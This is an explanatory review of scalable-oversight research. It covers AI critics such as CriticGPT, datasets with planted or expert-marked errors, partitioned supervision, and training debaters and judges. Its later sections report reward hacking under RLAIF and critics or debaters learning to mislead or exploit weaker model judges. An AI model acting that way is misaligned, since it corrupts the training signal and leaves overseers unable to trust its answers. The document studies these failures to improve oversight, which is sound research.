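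The researchers then asked people to find as many flaws as they could in new summaries, with or without eight critiques from the model. People found about 50 per cent more flaws with the critiques. To check that these flaws were real, the researchers had people write misleading summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Other people found the intended flaw 45 per cent of the time with the model's critiques and 27 per cent without them.

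That is a large improvement, but people still missed more than half of the planted flaws. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71 per cent of the assisted critiques and 73 per cent of the unassisted ones valid, so the model's help doesn't seem to have made people accept many more invented faults. However, these writers were judging criticism of their own work.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to computer programs. Contractors added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They tried to add bugs that an existing AI critic would miss at least one time in three. Raters could then use the descriptions to check whether a critique had found the known bug.

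The researchers trained a model called CriticGPT on ratings of such critiques. It caught more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time. Planted bugs are more severe on average than natural ones and harder for people to find, so performance on one kind may not carry over to the other.

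CriticGPT's critiques also included false bug reports, and longer critiques had more of them. People who edited the critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, so they helped mainly by removing false reports.

Invented faults matter most when real ones are rare. Suppose a critic objects to 80 per cent of flawed answers and 20 per cent of sound ones. If half of all answers are flawed, 80 per cent of its objections are to flawed answers. If only one answer in ten is flawed, 31 per cent are, and a judge who trusted every objection would reject more than two sound answers for each flawed answer rejected. A judge can often test an objection to a program by running the code. Without such a test, a judge who lacks expertise may not be able to tell an invented fault from a real one.

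Another way to test a critique is to use it to revise the answer. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), people write critiques of video captions, and a model uses the critiques to produce the final captions. The critique writers therefore have to find every error, avoid inventing any, and say how to fix each one.

### Marked errors

A judge can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason, and a dataset that records only right and wrong answers would count this as a success. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, therefore collected long solutions and arguments in which specialists had marked or described the errors. There are five datasets:

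| Dataset | Material | Who checked it | What they recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 problems from mathematics, science and finance, with sound and flawed solutions | The researchers | The wrong step |
| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical questions with GPT-4's answers | Two clinicians per question | Faults in the reasoning |
| CELS | 452 arguments about contract law, evidence law, Lojban and surgery | At least two specialists per sentence | Each flawed sentence |
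| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 science questions with sound and deceptive solutions | Specialists, most with doctorates | The first wrong step |
| Python650 | 648 programs, about half with a bug, and arguments for and against each | Two programmers per program | Faults in the arguments |

GPT-4 drafted the deceptive solutions for GPQA Diamond Plus, and the specialists revised most of them. They tried to make each error subtle enough to fool a non-expert who could search the web, but clear enough that another expert would agree on where it was.

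CELS covers the same subjects as the first experiment in the team's study of confirmation bias. Two older models generated arguments for both answers to 113 questions, which produced 4,843 sentences. Reviewers agreed that 1,896 were flawed and 2,057 were sound. Only one reviewer objected to each of the other 890 (18 per cent), so the researchers labelled them ambiguous.

With these marks, researchers can check whether a judge found the actual error, which is much harder than recognizing that there is one. In 92 per cent of cases, programmers could tell whether an argument about a program was right. When an argument was wrong, their reason matched another expert's only 60 per cent of the time, according to the language model that compared their descriptions.

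Researchers can also use marked errors to study how debaters win. The programmers found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments that reached the correct verdict on a program. If an honest debater won with such an argument, training would reward the bad reasoning along with the right answer. If judges do worse on harder questions, researchers could use the marks to find out whether both debaters had started using false arguments or the judges had just found sound arguments harder to follow.

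Researchers could also run sandwiching experiments with the specialists' marks as the answer key. On several of the datasets, Recchia and colleagues found gaps between weaker and stronger models that were large enough for this. But the newest models they tested date from early 2025, so experimenters would have to look for such gaps again in newer models.

The marks are sometimes doubtful. On 97 of the 319 medical questions, neither clinician chose the answer in the key, although they typically spent about half an hour on each question. The researchers flagged these questions as unreliable.

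The clinicians could also see GPT-4's answer, which may have influenced them. Partway through, the researchers told them that the model got only 20 per cent of these questions right. After that, the one clinician who had reviewed every question agreed with the model less often (58 per cent of questions, down from 69) and matched the answer key more often (58 per cent, up from 46). The other clinicians' rates hardly changed.

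People or models also added many of the errors on purpose. Recchia and colleagues note that a model trained to deceive might make different errors.

### Answers with nothing to quote

Some right answers have no single passage that supports them. For example, no quotation can show that a report never mentions a risk. The evidence may also be spread across a whole story, as in some of the QuALITY questions. Even accurate quotations can mislead. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review in which the highlighted passages praise the special effects and the theme, although the reviewer concludes that the film was terrible.

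Other questions can't be settled in advance by any evidence. Fok and Weld give the example of predicting whether someone will commit another crime. A judge can check the facts behind such a prediction, but the best available judgement may still turn out to be wrong.

A model may also recognize a pattern that it can't put into words. Saunders and colleagues found that their models were better at telling whether a summary was flawed than at describing the flaw, and saw no clear sign that this gap was shrinking in larger models. A judge therefore can't conclude that an answer is sound because a critic reports no flaws.

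Recchia and colleagues describe how this could distort debate. A model that has to defend its guess about the next word in a document may have good grounds for one word, based on many small statistical clues, but find another easier to defend. Training it to win debates could then teach it to choose the more defensible word over the more likely one. Rewarding models for answers with convincing quotations could have the same effect.

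## Turning judgements into labels and training signals

A model trained on judges' verdicts learns to write whatever the judges accept, so the quality of its answers depends on how often the judges are right and how easily the model can find their mistakes.

### From a verdict to a trained model

The path from a judged argument to a trained model has four steps:

1. One or more models answer a question and argue about the answer.
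2. A judge reads the arguments and chooses, often with a stated confidence.
3. The developers turn the choice into a label, such as "this answer is wrong", or into a reward, such as the judge's confidence in the answer.
4. A training algorithm makes text with a high reward more likely.

The same verdict can train a judge model to decide as people do, a debater model to win, or an answering model to give answers that withstand criticism.

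In 2022, Parrish and colleagues hoped that models could be trained to argue for competing answers and cite evidence. Researchers later did this, but with other data. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used transcripts of the 2023 debates between people and the later debates between copies of GPT-4. By 2026, researchers could start from models that already argued well when asked to.

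### Keeping only confident judgements

Without an answer key, developers can't remove the wrong verdicts, but they can remove the doubtful ones. In the debates run by Khan and colleagues, keeping only judgements with at least 75 per cent confidence left 65 per cent of the questions, and 94 per cent of those judgements were right. Overall accuracy was 88 per cent. If these figures describe the same judgements, 1,000 questions would divide up like this:

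| | Labels | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judgements | 1,000 | 880 | 120 | 88% |
| Confident, kept | 650 | 611 | 39 | 94% |
| Doubtful, discarded | 350 | 269 | 81 | 77% |

The threshold removes 81 wrong labels but also 269 right ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the kind of mistakes judges make. Random mistakes partly cancel out in training. As a rough rule, a two-way label that is wrong at random with probability e carries (1 − 2e)² as much information as a perfect one. By this measure, all 1,000 labels are worth about 578 perfect labels, and the 650 confident ones are worth about 503. Keeping all the labels but giving the doubtful ones less weight would raise the total to about 604.

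Mistakes that follow a pattern don't cancel out. If judges repeatedly accept the same kind of bad argument, the model can learn to produce it, and removing the 81 wrong labels may matter more than keeping the 269 right ones. A confidence threshold can't remove the mistakes that judges make confidently. It also tends to remove hard questions, where developers may need supervision most.

The gain in accuracy varies between experiments. In the 2022 follow-up by Parrish and colleagues, judges who read arguments abstained about three times as often under the strong incentive, but false trust fell by only five points. Developers therefore need some questions with known answers to measure the effect of a given threshold.

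Developers can also keep only the judges who agree most with one another, as Khan and colleagues did. This works well if judges make mistakes independently. But on a topic where most people share a misconception, it would remove the minority who are right.

### Ruling out wrong options

Some questions cross several fields, so no single expert can name the right answer. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* that a specialist can often still rule an answer out. A cardiologist who can't identify a disease may be able to say it isn't a heart condition.

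The method uses multiple-choice questions with K options and one specialist for each option. For each question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether that specialist's option is correct. A "yes" identifies the right answer, while a "no" only rules out one option.

These "no" verdicts are enough to estimate an AI system's accuracy. When the system is right, it never picks the option that the specialist ruled out. When it is wrong, it picks that option one time in K − 1 on average, because chance decided which wrong option the specialist would rule out. If q is the share of questions on which the system avoids the ruled-out option, then

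Accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, a system that avoids the ruled-out option 90 per cent of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70 per cent.

Ruling out an option gives less information than naming the right one. For a system with accuracy A, matching the precision of n right answers takes

n × (1 + (K − 2) / A)

With four options and 70 per cent accuracy, it takes about 386 "no" verdicts, each ruling out one option, to match 100 labels that give the right answer. With 16 options and 20 per cent accuracy, it takes 7,100. With two options, as in most debate experiments, ruling out one answer reveals the other, so a "no" verdict is as informative as the right answer.

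The formula also magnifies the specialists' mistakes. If their errors lowered q from 90 to 88 per cent in the four-option example, the estimated accuracy would fall from 70 to 64 per cent.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on existing benchmarks, using the answer keys to simulate the specialists' verdicts. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam benchmark, the small model GPT-5-nano scored 78 per cent when marked against the full answer key. Estimates from samples of 300 simulated verdicts averaged 77 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 8 points, compared with 2.4 points for estimates from 300 right answers. Estimates that combined verdicts and right answers usually varied less than estimates from either alone.

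Two programs also used the verdicts to search for better ways to organize a language model's work on a problem, scoring each design by how often it avoided the ruled-out options. The designs they found beat hand-made ones on science, mathematics and medical questions. The search changed only the procedure around the model. No real specialists took part, so the results don't show how often specialists would rule out a right answer, or what would happen if their fields overlapped.

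### Ruling on one claim at a time

A judge who can't assess a whole solution may still be able to tell whether one step fails. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, used this to mark answers in mathematics without an answer key. They count an answer as correct unless a critic can establish a specific fault in it:

1. A model writes a question and its own answer.
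2. The other models look for faults in both. A single upheld objection removes the question.
3. Another model answers the question. The model that wrote the question accepts this answer or names a fault in it.
4. The two models argue about the fault for up to five turns each. Other models then vote on it, and a person decides if they are not unanimous.

Eight models wrote 352 questions across 44 areas of mathematics and gave 2,464 answers to one another's questions. People with master's degrees or doctorates spent about 90 hours on the disputed claims, which is a little over two minutes per answer when averaged over all the answers. They could use any tool, including language models, so their rulings were not fully independent of AI.

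The method ranked the models in much the same order as three mathematics competitions did, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.85, where 1 means an identical order. But an answer that survives criticism can still be wrong. GPT-5.4 compared surviving answers to the same question and found 160 of 3,779 pairs incompatible, so at least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong.

The rate was 14 to 18 per cent in pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4 per cent between leading models. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that the method misses fewer errors as models improve. It could also mean that leading models make the same errors, which a search for contradictions would not find.

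An answer also fails if it leaves out so much that nobody can check it in the time allowed. This rule gives some protection against obfuscated arguments, but it can reject a correct proof that is hard to follow. Marro and colleagues used the rulings to rank models but did not train on them. The rulings would work better as training labels for mathematics and code than for QuALITY's interpretive questions, where a wrong answer may contain no single error a critic could point to.

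### Training debaters and their judge

Arnesen and colleagues report that Anthropic trained models to debate in 2023, but that this did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Their study, at New York University, was the first to find an improvement. It used QuALITY questions about stories that were hidden from the judge.

They first trained the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, on the human verdicts that Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues had recorded. Before this training, the judge was overconfident and agreed with a lone consultant 72 per cent of the time, although consultants were right only half the time. The training made it more accurate and better calibrated.

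The debater was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. It first learned to imitate recorded debates, then practised against itself. At each of its turns it wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. The reward r for a speech was the judge's average confidence in the debater's side at the end. The researchers converted the two rewards into a target for how strongly the model should prefer one speech to the other:

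P(first over second) = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂)))

If one speech led to 70 per cent confidence and the other to 50 per cent, the target was about 80 per cent in favour of the first. The reward did not depend on the answer key.

Training raised the debater's estimated win rate against other versions of itself from 31 to 67 per cent. On 433 new questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate (about 17 questions) with the fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only imitated transcripts. If each question counted once, this difference would be too small to produce the reported p-value of less than one in a million, so the test probably used repeated debates or the judge's confidence.

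Arnesen and colleagues also separated the benefit of hearing both sides from the benefit of debate. These are the judge's scores across all stages of training:

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Judges were nine points more accurate with debate than with a single consultant, and seven of those points came from hearing a case for each answer. They were just as accurate when each side gave only one speech as when the sides replied to each other, so there was little sign that rebuttals helped. Parrish and colleagues had found the same with people in 2022.

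Having an opponent affected what the models learned. The fully trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as the untrained ones, while trained consultants seemed to quote less and mostly repeated themselves.

Another model, GPT-4o, then judged the same arguments. The debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests they had partly learned what persuaded the original judge in particular.

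### Labels from a single critique

A verdict is useful as a reward only if the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues measured this on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. In the three model pairings where a critic helped, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than with a lone proposer, and rejected right ones about as often.

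They consider it worse to accept a wrong solution, which rewards the error, than to reject a right one, which only withholds a reward. The difference is smaller in training methods that compare solutions to the same problem, because a rejected right solution is then scored below an accepted wrong one.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In those three pairings, verdicts with and without later rebuttals agreed in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. Developers who only need labels could therefore save money by asking for one independent critique instead of a full debate.

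The size of the benefit also depended on the judge's instructions. In one pairing, simpler instructions improved the judge's verdicts on a lone proposer and reduced the benefit of debate from 14 points to 7, which was still significant.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal add mathematics problems and say that debate helps when the judge is capable enough. In their earlier paper, they stressed that the critic must be better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions. The same three pairings of critic and judge meet both conditions, so the results can't show which condition matters.

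### Training against a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues tested labels without training a model on them. A judge that labels ordinary answers well can still provide a poor training signal, because training reinforces whichever wrong answers the judge accepts. Gaining reward without doing the task properly is called reward hacking. In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* whether a critic reduces it in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a model replaces human raters.

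A model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was trained on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout. Except in one comparison run, the answer key was used only to measure results.

In the baseline, the model solved a problem and the judge gave eight separate verdicts on whether the final answer was right. The model's reward was the share of favourable verdicts. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that responded to the solution before the judge decided. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training updated both roles together.

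The baseline's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. With debate, accuracy reached a slightly higher peak and stayed close to it.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. Its advantage over the baseline could be larger than two points in practice, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training the baseline to catch it at its peak.

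The evidence comes from three baseline runs, four debate runs with different settings and one run with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the difference in peaks look more certain than it is. The solver also learned more slowly in the debate runs, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used half of each batch for the critic. Slower learning alone might delay reward hacking, but it doesn't obviously explain the higher peak.

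They also weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Accuracy then held up best when the solver could reply to the critic, although the reply had made no difference in early tests with the standard judge. Rebuttals may therefore be more useful when training against a weak judge than they were in the labelling study by Elasky and colleagues.

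In another preliminary test, the judge chose the better of two solutions, much as human raters do in RLHF. This led to reward hacking even faster than judging one solution at a time.

Debaters may still learn to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to this unless developers restrict the debaters. In early runs with no word limit, the critic eventually won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but also leave the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by another team in which answers became more accurate while the critic increasingly misled the judge.

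The problem also occurs outside debate. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that models can easily learn to exploit untrained model judges, even on school-level mathematics.

A misleading critic may be acceptable if the solver still improves. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. After training, developers keep only the solver's first answer. But a critic that wins against every solution would make training useless, because right and wrong answers would earn the same reward.

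Even an honest critic may struggle to convince the judge. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train critics. One critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. Another, rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent to learn from, or that the judge changed them too rarely.

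### What human judgements would add

Most of these studies used model judges, and their questions had known answers so that the researchers could measure success. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect model judges to remain the norm, because an AI agent's attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens. In their plan, people would write the debate rules and audit the results instead of judging every answer.

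Training produces too many debates for people to judge, even if each one is short. In each round, Arnesen and colleagues had their model practise both sides of 1,252 questions and generated four versions of every debate, for a total of about 10,000 debates. At five minutes each, people would need more than 800 hours to judge them.

Arnesen and colleagues showed that a smaller set of human judgements can train the model that judges the rest. The round-by-round probabilities from the 2023 debates could also help a model learn which replies should change its judgement. A model that imitates people will also copy their mistakes. Datasets with an answer key or marked errors would help developers find those mistakes and leave them out of the training data.

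Researchers could also use human judgements to test whether debaters trained against a model judge have become better at misleading people. Existing recordings can't be used for this, because the debaters in them had not trained against a judge. Neither Arnesen and colleagues nor Kenton and colleagues measured how people judged their trained models' arguments.

Such a test could be fairly small. Suppose people accept 20 per cent of a model's wrong answers before training. Researchers would need about 290 judgements of wrong answers from before training and 290 from after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 30 per cent at the usual significance level.

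This calculation requires knowing which answers are wrong. On questions without an answer key, auditors could still look for cases where people and the model judge disagree, then examine the disputed claims one at a time. This would miss any wrong answer that both accepted.
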